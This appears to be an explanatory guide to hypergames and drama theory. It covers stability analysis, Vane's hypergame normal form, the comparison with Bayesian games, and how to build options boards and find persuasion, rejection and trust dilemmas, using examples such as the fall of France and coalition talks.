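Germany's table has no equilibrium in the ordinary sense. If France moves north, Germany prefers the Ardennes. If Germany chooses the Ardennes, France prefers the Maginot Line. If France stays on the Maginot Line, Germany prefers the north, and if Germany goes north, France prefers the north too. In the level-two hypergame, the analyst can avoid this problem because Germany can predict France's choice from the game as France sees it, but other hypergames don't allow this.

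Fraser and Hipel's stability analysis handles these cases by also considering how the other player would respond to each move. It builds on the improvements and sanctions of metagame analysis but counts only sanctions that the other player would want to carry out. An outcome is stable for a player if every improvement open to that player would provoke such a sanction and leave the player no better off than before. An equilibrium is an outcome that is stable for all players.

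Two outcomes in Germany's table pass the test. In the first, France has moved north and Germany attacks through the Ardennes. France could raise its rank from 2 to 3 by returning to the Maginot Line, but Germany would then switch to the north, raising its own rank from 4 to 5 and cutting France's to 1. This deters France. In the second, France is on the Maginot Line and Germany attacks through the Ardennes. Germany could raise its rank from 4 to 5 by switching to the north, but France would then move north too, cutting Germany's rank to 3.

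To analyse a whole hypergame, Fraser and Hipel combine each player's preferences from its own game. An outcome that a player doesn't know about counts as stable for that player, because it cannot plan a move away from it. This rule lets strategic surprises appear among the results. The analysis therefore yields both of the equilibria just described for the fall of France, although France's own game gives it no reason to wait on the Maginot Line. Stability analysis finds outcomes where a conflict could settle, but the analyst still has to combine the players' actual choices to see which one they would reach. Kovach and colleagues report a proof that every hypergame, at any level, has at least one outcome that is stable in this sense.

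The analysis also assumes that players can switch freely between options, which is doubtful here. If the French move, an army already in the Ardennes can't easily attack somewhere else instead. The graph model for conflict resolution handles this by drawing each state of a dispute as a point and each possible move as an arrow, so an irreversible move has an arrow in only one direction. Without an arrow from the Ardennes to the north, Germany loses its sanction and the first equilibrium is no longer stable for France. Yasir Aljefri, Hipel and colleagues added hypergames to this model in papers from 2017 and 2018, first for level one and then more generally. The graph model is worth the extra work when some moves are irreversible.

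### The hypergame normal form

Russell Vane's hypergame normal form, set out in his 2000 doctoral dissertation, helps a single player choose a plan. The player starts with an ordinary payoff table for the full game. Above the table, the player lists several ways the opponent may be thinking and gives each a probability.

Trencsenyi and colleagues illustrate a hypergame with rock-paper-scissors, in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The row player suspects that the column player may not realise that scissors is allowed.

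| How Column may be playing | Row's probability | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without scissors | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| As people play online | 0.25 | 0.326 | 0.346 | 0.328 |
| At random | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Weighted average | | 0.415 | 0.420 | 0.165 |

Against the weighted average, paper beats rock 41.5 per cent of the time and loses to scissors 16.5 per cent of the time, so it earns Row about 0.25 per round. Playing at random earns 0. But Row may have misjudged Column, who may be waiting with scissors. Vane therefore adds a number g, the fear of being outguessed, which runs from 0 to 1:

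value of a plan = (1 − g) × expected payoff + g × worst-case payoff

If g is the chance of being outguessed, always playing paper has a value of 0.25(1 − g) − g, because its worst case is −1. This value falls below 0 when g passes about 0.2, so a player who thinks g is higher than that should play at random.

In this form, an option the opponent has dismissed stays in the table with a probability of zero, so the planner keeps it in view. But ranks are no longer enough. The planner needs numerical payoffs, a probability for each way of thinking, and a value for g, all of which are hard to obtain. In a simulated cyber-attack that Kovach and colleagues describe, the attacker needed 3,000 to 5,000 rounds to learn, to within 5 per cent, how often the defender used each way of playing. Governments in a crisis do not get that many tries, though network attackers may.

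### Hypergames for software agents

Most new work on hypergames concerns software. For the current version of their survey, Trencsenyi and colleagues started from 380 results of a search in April 2026 and found 123 works that made real use of hypergames. In 49 of these, hypergames guided, or could guide, the behaviour of agents such as network defenders, robots and simulated people.

Cybersecurity is the largest field, mainly because defenders can use decoys to give attackers a false picture of a network. Of the 49 studies, 33 involve repeated interaction, whereas the early case studies usually examined a single decision. Thirty-six use Bennett's multi-level hypergames, 11 use the normal form, and 2 combine them. A few recent studies use hypergames with large language models, for instance to test whether the models reason about one another as people do in guessing games.

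The field is still small and rather theoretical. Two pairs of researchers account for nearly a third of the studies, and nearly half the studies contain no experiment or working system. The survey classes 15 studies as practical, a label that includes systems tested only in realistic simulations. Of these 15, 9 use a simplified form of hypergame. The field also lacks a widely used language for describing hypergames to a computer.

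The survey contains little about hypergames as a way of helping people structure a problem, because it left out 74 works in which only an outside analyst used the hypergame. Its figures therefore can't show whether that use is growing or declining.

### Could a Bayesian game do the same job?

John Harsanyi's Bayesian games, which are ten years older than hypergames, also represent players with different beliefs, and economists use them far more. In a Bayesian game, each player may be one of several types, each with its own preferences and its own probabilities for the other players' types. All the players know every possible type and what each type believes, but a player may not know which types the others are.

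Harsanyi argued that this framework could cover every kind of uncertainty about a game. If one player doesn't realise that another is involved, the analyst includes the other player in the first player's game, with staying out as the only option. If a player thinks an option is impossible, the analyst includes the option with a payoff so low that nobody would choose it. All the differences between the players' views then become differences over preferences, which types can represent.

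Sasaki and Kijima turned this argument into a general procedure and showed that it converts any level-one hypergame into a Bayesian game. They also proved that the main equilibria match. For example, the choices in a hyper Nash equilibrium correspond to a standard equilibrium of the Bayesian game. Later work extended the conversion to hypergames with more levels. Kovach and colleagues object that the claim to cover "any" hypergame is too strong because Sasaki and Kijima did not consider Vane's normal form. The objection to the wording is fair, but Vane's normal form already uses probabilities, so it hardly shows that hypergames can be analysed without them.

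The mathematical objection is therefore largely right, because a suitable Bayesian game can make the same predictions as a basic hypergame. But that Bayesian game has to be unusual. In the example where Row sees the prisoner's dilemma and Column sees chicken, each player is certain that the other sees the same game they do, so both give zero probability to the situation they are actually in. Most work on Bayesian games rules this out by assuming that the players' beliefs all come from one consistent set of probabilities. The players also can't correct the zero using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, because it can't raise a probability from zero whatever the evidence.

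Bennett argued that real players do not work out probabilities for what their opponents want, so models should not assume they do. This is a good reason to prefer hypergames for describing how people think. It is a less convincing argument that hypergames avoid subjective numbers, because leaving an option out of a player's game is as strong a judgement as giving it a probability of zero.

The case for hypergames is strongest when a player has never thought of an option. *Knowledge Transfer as a Rational Choice* distinguishes this condition, called unawareness, from ordinary incomplete information, in which players can at least conceive of what they don't know. A Bayesian analyst has to model the unaware player as knowing about the option but being certain that nobody will use it. This predicts the same choice but misdescribes the player, which leads to the wrong advice. A player who has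 dismissed an option needs evidence that it's feasible, while a player who has never thought of it first needs somebody to mention it. The Ardennes attack, however, fits the Bayesian description quite well, because French generals knew the forest was there and had ruled out an attack through it.

Hypergames are also useful in work with clients, because people can fill in and compare two small tables without learning about types. They are less suitable when doubt is a matter of degree. A French general in 1940 could not have used a hypergame made of ranks to work out how likely an Ardennes attack had to be before it was worth holding back ten divisions.

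### Common errors

The most common mistake is to treat the analyst's own view as the true game and everyone else's as a distortion of it. In the French case, Germany's table is only one view of the game, even though it contains the option that won. It shows France preferring to move north when Germany attacks the Maginot Line over moving north when Germany attacks in the north, while France's own table ranks these outcomes the other way round. The difference doesn't affect the result, since France can't choose where Germany attacks, but an analyst who treated Germany's table as the real game would get France's preferences wrong. It helps to write the analyst's view on a separate sheet with the analyst's name on it, and to ask for evidence for it as for any other view.

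A related mistake is to let a client describe the other side's game as well as its own. If a manufacturer's managers describe their supplier's game, the model can show how they expect the supplier to behave, but not where they are wrong. Somebody else should build the supplier's game from the supplier's statements and past behaviour, before seeing what the managers wrote.

An analyst can also mistakenly put into one player's table something that only another player knew. For example, an analyst who knows about the Ardennes attack may give France a reason to hold back reserves, which removes the surprise from the model. Analysts can catch this mistake by asking, for each option in a player's game, how that player would have known about it.

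Software can introduce errors too. Brumley's program gave the right results for France and Normandy, but in a dispute over a North Dakota water project, with four parties and nine options, it found only two of the seven known equilibria. It had counted improvements that some parties could not make. Checking a few outcomes by hand, including some that the program rejected, can catch such faults.

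## Building an options board and finding the dilemmas

An options board is a table of what each character wants, what it says it will do, and which of these statements the others doubt. Once the board is full, finding the dilemmas is mechanical and takes a few minutes by hand on a small board. Filling the board takes more judgement, because one wrong mark can lead the analyst to attribute a dilemma to the wrong character.

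### The parts of a board

*The Role of Drama Theory in Negotiation* (Bryant, 2010) uses a small political example. A government with a failing economy can stay in power only by making a deal with a radical party. The government's supporters will accept the deal only if the radicals moderate their agenda. If the talks fail, the government will have to call an election, which the opposition would probably win, leaving the radicals on the margins again.

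| Option | Stated intentions | Government's position | Radicals' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government: call an election | Yes ? | Open | No |
| Radicals: moderate their agenda | No | Yes | No |

Each row is an option, listed under its owner, the character that would carry it out. The first column shows everyone's stated intentions. Together these form the threatened future, in which the radicals refuse to moderate and the government calls an election. Each of the other columns shows one character's position, which covers both its own options and the other side's. The question mark means that the radicals doubt the government will call an election.

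Authors have marked yes and no with 1 and 0, Y and N, ticks and crosses, or solid and hollow squares. Some call the options "cards", as Howard does in his CCRP book.

An open entry can mean several things. Bryant imagines Alf and Bet walking straight towards each other in a corridor, each wanting the other to step aside. Bet could also tell people afterwards who gave way, and Alf wants her to keep quiet. If Bet has not said whether she will tell, her stated intention is open and Alf has to guess. If she does not mind either way, her position is open. The government's position on the election is open because whether it wants one depends on what the radicals do. By convention, a character that uses an option as a threat or a promise leaves that option open in its own position.

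It is easiest to build a board outwards from the quarrel:

1. Write down the option the characters are openly arguing about, and each character's position on it.
2. Ask what each character says it will do if nobody gives way. This usually adds the threats as new rows.
3. Fill in every character's position on the new rows.
4. Go down the column of stated intentions and ask, for each entry, which of the other characters doubt it.

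The order is not strict, because an analyst may notice one character's threat only while working out another's position. For example, the radicals' wish to avoid an election matters in these talks only because the government has somehow conveyed that it might call one.

### Why only communicated statements count

A character's position, stated intentions and expressed doubts together make up its stand. Characters convey their stands to one another through words or behaviour, and any part of a stand may be false. The government may be bluffing about the election. The radicals may be privately certain that it isn't, but say they doubt the threat in order to weaken it.

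The analyst records these statements anyway because the other characters have to answer them. If the radicals call the threat empty, the government has to make it look real, whether or not the radicals meant what they said. *Epistemic Disturbance in the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) builds the same idea into the mathematics of the graph model. It deals with actions that leave the physical situation unchanged but alter what others think they can safely do. The definitions don't depend on whether the actor has an option or wants to use it, so they include bluffs.

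The paper also shows that the effect depends on how the observer handles evidence. If an observer responds only to evidence that others can and will act, the others' displays can deter it but never provoke it. An observer that responds only to evidence that others can't or won't act can be provoked but not deterred. On an options board, the first observer would erase question marks but never add any.

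The rule leaves out whether a doubt is sincere, which an adviser needs to know. Evidence, such as a government party starting to select its candidates, may overcome a sincere doubt but will not overcome a feigned one. The client's guesses about who is lying are therefore worth keeping on a separate, private sheet.

Filling a board from what people say is also harder than the theory suggests. In Bryant's example, the government says only that the radicals must moderate their agenda, so the other five entries and the question mark are all inferences. These are reasonable, since a party that has not agreed to moderate can be taken to be refusing, but two analysts could disagree about whether the government has threatened an election. DT2 is based on observable evidence only to the extent that the analyst can point to the words or actions behind each mark.

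### The three dilemmas

An intention flouts a position if it is the opposite of what the position asks for, and meets the position if it is the same. If the position is open, the intention does neither. DT2 defines its three dilemmas in these terms, for any two characters A and B:

- A's persuasion dilemma with B consists of B's intentions that A does not doubt and that flout A's position.
- A's rejection dilemma with B consists of A's own intentions that B doubts and that flout B's position.
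- A's trust dilemma with B consists of B's intentions that meet A's position but that A doubts.

A character with a persuasion dilemma can't see how to change the other's mind. One with a rejection dilemma can't convince the other that it will hold out. One with a trust dilemma has the promise it wanted but can't rely on it. Each dilemma is a set of intentions, so A can have a single persuasion dilemma with B that covers several options.

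The definitions fit together. For any intention of A's on which B has taken a position, there are four possibilities:

| | B believes the intention | B doubts the intention |
|---|---|---|
| It flouts B's position | B has a persuasion dilemma with A | A has a rejection dilemma with B |
| It meets B's position | No dilemma | B has a trust dilemma with A |

Every intention that conflicts with someone's position therefore creates a dilemma, either for the character who holds the intention or for the one whose position it conflicts with, depending on whether the intention is doubted. It also follows that if nobody has a dilemma and no intention is open, everyone intends what the others want and everyone believes it. This is the central theorem of drama theory, and under DT2 the table shows it directly.

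Bryant also sorts persuasion and rejection dilemmas into two modes, position and threat. The radicals refuse to moderate because they do not want to, so their intention is also their position. This puts the government's persuasion dilemma in position mode, written Per(p). The government threatens an election only to apply pressure, so its rejection dilemma is in threat mode, written Rej(t). The mode matters because the parties cannot settle until a position changes, whereas a threat can lapse after they settle.

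The treatment of undeclared intentions is unsettled. Under Bryant's summary of the 2010 rules, A has a persuasion dilemma if B won't say whether it will do what A wants. But in his step-by-step instructions, the analyst ignores open entries when checking for disagreement, and in an example from the year before he counted no dilemma for a character that had not answered an offer. Analysts can reasonably choose either rule if they say which one they are using, though it is often better to ask the silent party for an answer before counting dilemmas.

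### The search, row by row

1. Take the first option and note its owner and the owner's stated intention.
2. Choose another character and read its position on that row. If the position is open, move on to the next character.
3. Decide whether the intention flouts or meets that position.
4. Check whether that character doubts the intention.
5. Look up the result in the table of four possibilities. Write the dilemma beside the row, with the names of both characters.
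6. Repeat for the remaining characters, then for the remaining rows.

With n options and m characters, this takes at most n(m − 1) comparisons, so a board with ten options and three characters needs at most 20. Bryant's own routine goes through the board several times, looking for one kind of dilemma on each pass. It starts by checking whether any intention contradicts a position. If none does, the characters have at least a provisional agreement, and only trust dilemmas can arise.

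Finding the dilemmas on the coalition board takes two comparisons between one party's intention and the other's position. In the top row, the government intends to call an election, but the radicals' position is that it should not. The radicals doubt that the government will call one, so the government has a rejection dilemma with them. In the bottom row, the radicals intend not to moderate, but the government's position is that they should. The government does not doubt the radicals' intention, so it has a persuasion dilemma with them.

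| Option | Owner's intention | Other character's position | Doubted? | Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call an election | Yes | No | Yes | Government: rejection, Rej(t) |
| Moderate their agenda | No | Yes | No | Government: persuasion, Per(p) |

The government has both dilemmas and the radicals have none. According to the theory, the government is under pressure to change something, while the radicals can wait, even though an election would probably hurt them too.

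Bryant (2009), in *Dilemma elimination for achieving compliance*, found the same pattern in the dispute between Iran and the West over uranium enrichment. Iran intended to continue its nuclear programme and the West did not doubt that it would, but Iran doubted that the West would carry out its threat of further sanctions. The West therefore had a persuasion dilemma over the programme and a rejection dilemma over the sanctions, while Iran had no dilemmas.

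President Obama then offered talks and declared that more sanctions would follow if there was no progress by the end of the year. In the second board, Bryant supposes that Iran now believed the threat. This removes only one question mark, but it also removes the West's rejection dilemma and gives Iran a persuasion dilemma. There are still two dilemmas, as there must be while the same two intentions go against the other side's position.

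Before looking for dilemmas, the analyst can count the places where an option owner's intention goes against another character's position. This count provides a check on the persuasion and rejection dilemmas found later. When those are counted option by option, their total must equal it. If it doesn't, the analyst has missed a dilemma or counted one twice.

The first Iran board also has a question mark in the column for the West's position, because the West doubted that Iran would halt its programme even if it agreed to. This doubt did not yet create a dilemma, because Iran had not agreed to halt. If Iran had agreed and the West had still doubted it, the West would have had a trust dilemma.

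The search for dilemmas uses only the marks on the board, so an analyst can do it without knowing what the options are about. *Confronting complexity*, an article by practitioners, describes a colleague who helped a client with a highly classified dispute. The client could not reveal who the parties were or what they could do, so they worked with labels such as "Party A". However, an analyst in that situation could not have checked whether the options were real choices or whether the intentions had ever been stated.

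### Why DT1 finds three dilemmas in the same dispute

DT1 starts from preferences between whole outcomes. For the coalition talks, Bryant assumes that the government would rather accept the radicals' position than face the threatened future, and that the radicals would rather face the threatened future than accept the government's position. The radicals also doubt the election threat. On these assumptions the government has three dilemmas:

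- a rejection dilemma, because it prefers the radicals' position to the threatened future
- a persuasion dilemma, because the radicals prefer the threatened future to its position
- a threat dilemma, because the radicals do not believe it would call the election

The extra dilemma comes from counting one weakness twice. The threatened future is an election with no moderation. If the government drops its threat and nothing else changes, there is no election and no moderation, which is the radicals' position. Asking whether the government would back out of its threat is therefore the same as asking whether it would accept that position. In DT2, the analyst asks only whether the radicals doubt the government's intention to call an election, and finds one dilemma.

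The two questions can have different answers on a larger board. Suppose the radicals also demanded a ministry, and the government would rather face an election than give them one. The government might still prefer carrying on without a deal to calling an election. Under DT1, it would then have a threat dilemma but no rejection dilemma, and the radicals would have a persuasion dilemma. Under DT2, the difficulties are the same, but each is tied to an option. The government has a rejection dilemma over the election, and the radicals have a persuasion dilemma over the ministry. The merger loses no information in this case, and the link to specific options is why Bryant calls the new version more precise.

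DT2 also requires less guesswork. A DT1 analyst has to decide whether the party would rather return to the margins than moderate its agenda, even though no radical has said that it would. A DT2 analyst only needs to know that the radicals are refusing and that the government believes them.

That guess can matter, though. If the radicals really would prefer an election to moderation, the government's threat can fail even if they believe it completely. Only the DT1 board shows this risk.

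### From six dilemmas to three, and then five

*Drama theory as the behavioural rationale in agent-based models* (Bryant, 2004) lists the six dilemmas of DT1, each worded as a preference. The table gives the conditions under which character A has each dilemma with character B, and what became of the dilemma in later versions.

| Dilemma | A has it in DT1 if | DT2 | Version 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
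| Persuasion | B prefers the threatened future to A's position | Redefined by doubts | Kept |
| Rejection | A prefers B's position to the threatened future | Redefined by doubts | Kept |
| Threat | A could do better by not carrying out its threat | Merged into rejection | Absent |
| Positioning | A prefers B's position to its own | Dropped | Absent |
| Trust | B could gain by breaking an agreement | Redefined by doubts | Kept |
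| Cooperation | A could gain by breaking an agreement | Dropped | Restored |
| Sufficiency | Not defined | Not defined | Added |

The positioning dilemma is fairly common, though it sounds impossible. A negotiator may argue for a compromise as the only realistic outcome while privately preferring what former allies are still demanding. Bryant thinks dilemmas of this kind don't matter enough to keep. DT2 could not easily keep it anyway, because it depends on a private preference that an observer may never hear about.

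Bryant drops the cooperation dilemma because it only mirrors another character's trust dilemma. A manufacturer that doubts its supplier's promise to hold prices for two years has a trust dilemma. In DT1 the supplier would also have a cooperation dilemma, because it could gain by breaking its word, but it need not worry about this until the manufacturer reacts.

This is tidy in theory but awkward for a consultant working for the supplier. A DT2 board would show no dilemma for the client, although its promise is worth little until the manufacturer believes it. Version 2.5, the current form of the method, adds no information to the board but restores the cooperation dilemma, so that the doubted party is also shown to have a problem. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, Saddam Hussein said that Iraq was not developing weapons of mass destruction, and the United States did not believe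 him. Under version 2.5, the United States had a trust dilemma and Saddam had a cooperation dilemma.

The sufficiency dilemma is a more substantial addition. A character faces it when its threat is too weak to make the other side give way. DT1 included this in the persuasion dilemma, which *Confronting complexity* sums up as "our threat is insufficient". DT2 lost that information along with the preferences.

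An example in the same article shows why it helps to separate the two problems. A student said that her son refused to do his chores and that docking his pocket money had little effect, especially as she tended to give in. If she gives in, her son has reason to doubt the threat, which gives her a rejection dilemma. If he doesn't care about the money, she has a sufficiency dilemma, and being stricter won't help. Diagnosing the sufficiency dilemma means judging how much he cares, which brings back some of the guesswork about preferences that DT2 had removed.

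Version 2.5 also uses separate marks for doubts about whether a character is willing to do something and doubts about whether it is able to. *Epistemic Disturbance in the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* likewise distinguishes capability from intention. In the coalition talks, the radicals might think the prime minister would lose their nerve, or that the party could not afford a campaign. The government would answer the first doubt by committing itself in public and the second by raising money.

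### Telling which version a text uses

Authors do not always say which version they are using, and the two versions can define the same word differently. Anything published before mid-2007 uses DT1, but later work may use either. *Confronting complexity* is dedicated to Howard's memory, so it appeared after his death in 2008, yet it still uses DT1. In its main example, an employee called Samantha threatens to quit unless she gets a pay rise now, and her boss offers a later one. The board has a question mark because the boss doubts that she will leave. It is recognisable as DT1 because it also has arrows, which show that she would rather accept the later rise than quit, and that he would rather lose her than pay more now.

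These signs are more reliable than the date:

- Arrows or rankings between outcomes, or dilemmas defined by what a character "prefers", point to DT1.
- A threat or positioning dilemma points to DT1. Some early texts call rejection "inducement" and persuasion "deterrence".
- Three dilemmas defined by doubts, especially with the labels Per(p) or Rej(t), point to DT2.
- A sufficiency dilemma, or separate marks for "unable" and "unwilling", point to version 2.5.

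A cooperation dilemma could belong to DT1 or to version 2.5, so the reader has to check the author's definition. Question marks on a board don't show which version it follows, because DT1 boards also use them. Column order is a weak clue. DT2 always puts the threatened future first and many DT1 boards put it between the two positions, but Bryant's DT1 board for Alf and Bet also has it first. The list of dilemmas in *Confronting complexity* misprints "trust" as a second "threat" in the entry about other people's promises.

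### Software

Confrontation Manager is a software package first sold in 2005. Andrew Tait wrote most of it in close consultation with Howard, mainly for defence users. It links the boards of related disputes, finds the dilemmas and describes how a character might escape each one. It uses DT1, so its results won't always match a DT2 analysis done by hand.

Howard was working on an online program for DT2, called OEDIPUS, when he died. Bryant wrote another, STORYLINE, for his training courses. Confronteer, an iPhone app, also uses DT2, and Dilemma Explorer uses version 2.5. For a board with two or three characters, a spreadsheet or a sheet of paper is enough. Software saves more time when an analyst wants to keep changing a large board to see which dilemmas result. It can't verify that anyone really holds the positions or doubts the analyst has entered.

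### Common errors and how to check for them

Analysts sometimes record an intention because it would make sense, although nobody has conveyed it. Suppose an analyst records that the radicals intend to join the opposition in a vote of no confidence. The government opposes this and the board shows no doubt about it, so the government gains a persuasion dilemma. Its advisers may then spend a week responding to a threat that nobody has made. The best protection is to note the source of every entry, such as a speech, a letter or a troop movement, and remove any entry without one.

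A related mistake, which *Confronting complexity* describes as typical of novices, is to list everything a character believes it could do. What matters in a confrontation is what the others think it can do. But the article's own example of security planning shows the limits of that advice. A client was considering scanners at a building's entrance to deter terrorists. When analysts put themselves in the terrorists' place, they saw that the queue for the scanners would itself be a target, outside the secure area. Terrorists would be unlikely to announce that option beforehand. Somebody should therefore look for hidden options and record them on the private sheet or in a hypergame.

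An option that nobody on the board controls, such as "win the election", produces dilemmas over something no character can promise or refuse. Options are harder to handle when the parties disagree about who controls them. *Confronting complexity* describes a manager who had to discipline an employee under company policy. The employee was convinced that the manager could stop the process and threatened to take her to court. The disciplinary action belongs on the board as the manager's option, even though she had no choice, because the employee believed she did. A note beside the row should say that the manager denies having control. Otherwise her advisers may look for concessions she has no power to make, when her task is to convince the employee that the decision is not hers.

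Each question mark also needs the doubter's initials beside it. The doubter is usually obvious with two characters but may not be with three. Suppose the opposition joins the coalition board, and its position is that the government should call an election. If the radicals doubt the government's intention, the government has a rejection dilemma with the radicals. If the opposition doubts it, the opposition has a trust dilemma with the government, because the opposition wants the election and can't count on getting it. Without initials, a question mark in that cell could mean either dilemma or both.

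A missing question mark can be just as misleading, because the procedure treats it as belief. If the analyst forgot to ask whether the government doubts the radicals' refusal, the board will show a persuasion dilemma for the government. But the government might think the radicals are bluffing, in which case the radicals have a rejection dilemma instead. It is safer to write "believed" or "doubted" against every intention for each of the other characters, and to leave a blank only where nobody has asked yet.

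As a last check, the analyst can compare the finished board with how the characters are behaving. If the board shows no dilemmas for the radicals but their leaders are calling the prime minister's office every hour, the board is probably missing an option, a doubt or a character.

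## Finding ways out of a dilemma and rehearsing them

A finished options board shows which characters are stuck and over what. Drama theory then sets out the ways to escape each dilemma and the new trouble each escape may cause, but it does not calculate which move is best. Advisers to a stuck character, such as the government in the coalition talks, can try the escapes on paper or in a role-play before the next meeting.

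### How an episode unfolds

Drama theorists divide a dispute into episodes. Each begins with scene-setting, when events give certain parties an issue to settle. In the coalition talks, the failing economy creates that issue.

In the build-up, the characters tell each other what they want and what they will do if they don't get it. This stage ends at the moment of truth, when everyone has conveyed a position and a stated intention and regards the others' as final. An options board shows the positions and stated intentions at that moment, so an analyst who draws one earlier has to guess some of the entries.

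In the next stage, the climax, the characters face their dilemmas and tempers rise. If they still disagree, each has to make its threats believable or get the others to change their minds. If they have agreed, they have to convince one another they will keep their promises. Under this pressure they may change what they want, think of something new or bring in somebody else.

Then the talking stops, and each character decides alone whether to do what it said. The theory assumes that characters now reason like players in an ordinary game. After the talks fail, the prime minister asks whether an election is really better than struggling on without a majority. The government may back down or ask for another meeting, which returns everyone to the build-up. If it does call the election, the campaign is a new episode with a different cast, since the opposition now matters as much as the radicals.

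### Ways out of a persuasion dilemma

Every way out of a dilemma changes at least one mark on the board or adds a row or a character. The analyst can therefore work out its consequences by searching the changed board for dilemmas.

The government has a persuasion dilemma because the radicals are refusing to moderate and it believes them.

| Way out | In the coalition talks | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
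| Give in | The government accepts the radicals' agenda as it stands | The government's supporters oppose the deal and have a persuasion dilemma with it |
| Change the other side's mind | The radicals decide that an election would ruin them and promise to moderate | If the government doubts the promise, it has a trust dilemma |
| Challenge the refusal | The government says the radicals will give way at the last minute | The radicals have a rejection dilemma |
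| Invent an option | The government offers to adopt part of the radicals' programme | If the radicals doubt the offer, they have a trust dilemma |
| Change the cast | The government turns to a small centre party instead | If that party refuses its terms, the government has a persuasion dilemma with it |

The government can change the radicals' minds by making moderation easier to accept, for example by letting them present it as their own idea, or by making the alternative worse. Bennett (2004), in *Confrontation Analysis: Prediction, Interpretation or Diagnosis?*, points out that a character can logically do both at once but will find it hard. People tend to justify harsher threats by portraying their opponents as villains, and then struggle to explain why they want a deal with them.

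### Ways out of a rejection dilemma

The government's other problem is that the radicals doubt its threat to call an election.

| Way out | In the coalition talks | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | The government promises not to call an election | If the radicals doubt the promise, they have a trust dilemma |
| Make the threat credible | The government starts selecting candidates and booking halls | The radicals believe it and have a persuasion dilemma |
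| Change the other side's mind | The radicals decide they would gain seats and now want an election | If they still doubt that the government will call one, they have a trust dilemma |
| Invent an option | The government threatens to drop a bill the radicals want, which would cost it little | The radicals believe it and have a persuasion dilemma over the bill |
| Change the cast | The governing party's conference takes over the decision on the election | If the government wants to back down and the conference refuses, the government has a persuasion dilemma with it |

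Bennett lists some familiar ways of making a threat credible. A negotiator may say that the members would never stand for a compromise, or that the party has already sacrificed too much to change course. The extreme version is to remove the choice, as with a missile system that launches on warning and can't be turned off. This makes the threat believable but is dangerous if the other side doesn't give way, because the party then has to carry out a threat it never wanted to carry out.

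Making a threat credible also adds to the other side's dilemmas without resolving the conflict. As Alf and Bet walk towards each other in the corridor, each has a rejection dilemma because neither believes the other would rather collide than step aside. If Alf gets angry enough to be believed, his dilemma disappears, but Bet keeps hers and gains a persuasion dilemma. She may respond by getting angry too. Alf could instead suggest that everyone keep to the left, a rule that would help them both the next time they meet.

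### From conflict to a doubtful agreement

Suppose the government offers to adopt part of the radicals' programme, which adds a row to the board. To end the deadlock, the radicals also have to change both their intention and their position on moderating, and the government has to withdraw its election threat. After these changes, the board looks like this.

| Option | Stated intentions | Government's position | Radicals' position |
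|---|---|---|---|
| Government: call an election | No | Open | No |
| Government: adopt part of the programme | Yes ? | Open | Yes |
| Radicals: moderate their agenda | Yes | Yes | Open |

No intention now goes against anyone's position, so the conflict has become an agreement. But the question mark shows that the radicals doubt the government will adopt their policies once it is safely in power. The government no longer has its two dilemmas, but the radicals have a trust dilemma. Their doubt may come from arguments inside their own party, where some members think the leaders have given up too much for a promise.

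| Way out | In the coalition talks | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | The radicals stop asking for the reforms | They have less reason to moderate, and if they refuse again, the government has a persuasion dilemma |
| Make the promise credible | The government publishes a bill and a date for the vote | Nothing, if this convinces the radicals |
| Remove the temptation | The radicals warn that they will bring the government down if the bill is late | If the bill is late and the government doubts the warning, the radicals have a rejection dilemma |
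| Invent an option | The two sides exchange one reform for one concession at a time | A smaller trust dilemma may arise at each step |
| Change the cast | A respected former minister agrees to guarantee the timetable | The radicals may have a trust dilemma with the guarantor |

The radicals have the dilemma, but the government is better placed to remove it. An adviser to the government should therefore look at the radicals' trust dilemmas as well as the government's own. These are easiest to deal with before the radicals' members start asking why the group agreed.

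### Emotion and commitment

Most of these ways out depend on one character persuading another to believe something it has good reason to doubt. The government would rather not call an election, so its threat to call one is unwilling. Its promise to adopt the radicals' policies is also unwilling if it would gain by breaking that promise. Howard's answer was emotion, as with the furious driver in chicken. An angry prime minister may no longer care about the consequences of an election, and a friendly one may no longer be tempted to break the promise.

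The emotion has to fit the message. A prime minister will not convince anyone by threatening an election with a smile or promising cooperation angrily. The theory also links giving in to particular feelings. A character feels resignation when it abandons a demand the other side will never accept, and something closer to despair when it stops hoping that the other side will keep its word.

The economist Robert Frank made a similar argument in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). If a thief steals a briefcase, the owner may lose more in wages by going to court than the briefcase is worth. A thief who knows that the owner thinks only about money can steal it safely. But an owner known to have a temper will go to court anyway, so the thief leaves the briefcase alone. Frank called this a commitment problem and argued that a person who is visibly prone to anger or guilt may do better than one who always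 calculates.

In Frank's account, a person has a lasting temperament that others can recognise before a confrontation, partly because some signs of emotion are hard to fake. In drama theory, the emotion arises during the confrontation, just when the character needs to be believed, which is also when a bluffer would choose to look furious. The other side therefore has less reason to believe the emotion in Howard's version.

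If the prime minister will calculate coolly in the last stage of the episode, once the talks are over, the radicals can ignore the anger and wait for it to pass. But Bennett's account suggests that people find reasons for what they felt. A prime minister who was angry on Monday may have decided by Friday that giving way would invite every small party to make demands, and that reason can outlast the anger. The radicals should listen for such reasons and find out whether the prime minister gives them to anyone else.

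### Why reasons and evidence matter

Howard's theorem that nobody should ever believe anybody applies even when two parties want the same thing. In the stag hunt, both hunters like the joint hunt best. But a hunter who plans to catch hares gets 3 if the other goes after the stag and only 2 if both catch hares, so that hunter will also say "I'm hunting the stag." An honest hunter would say the same, so the other hunter learns nothing from the words alone.

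The theorem is still too strong. A statement that carries no information gives the listener no reason to believe or disbelieve it. Also, sometimes nobody gains from lying. If two friends are trying to find each other at a station and one says "I'm at the north entrance", the other can safely believe it. The argument applies when a speaker would want to be believed even if the statement were false, which covers most threats and promises.

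Howard concludes that in these cases emotion needs support from reasons and evidence. The government can point out that it would lose its supporters by breaking the deal, and can show the radicals a draft bill. Game theorists call messages "cheap talk" when they bind nobody and don't themselves change the payoffs. Drama theorists reply that their characters are doing something different, because each is trying to convince the others that it has really bound itself.

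That reply is right about some messages. A prime minister who breaks a pledge made on television may lose votes, and selecting candidates takes time and money, but someone who shouts in a private meeting gives up almost nothing. Bennett accepts that people can fake emotion and argue insincerely, but says that faking has drawbacks. Whether something is cheap talk therefore depends on the message, and a question mark on an options board doesn't show which messages are. Analysts can note beside each threat or promise what its maker would lose by going back on it.

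### Does the theory predict anything?

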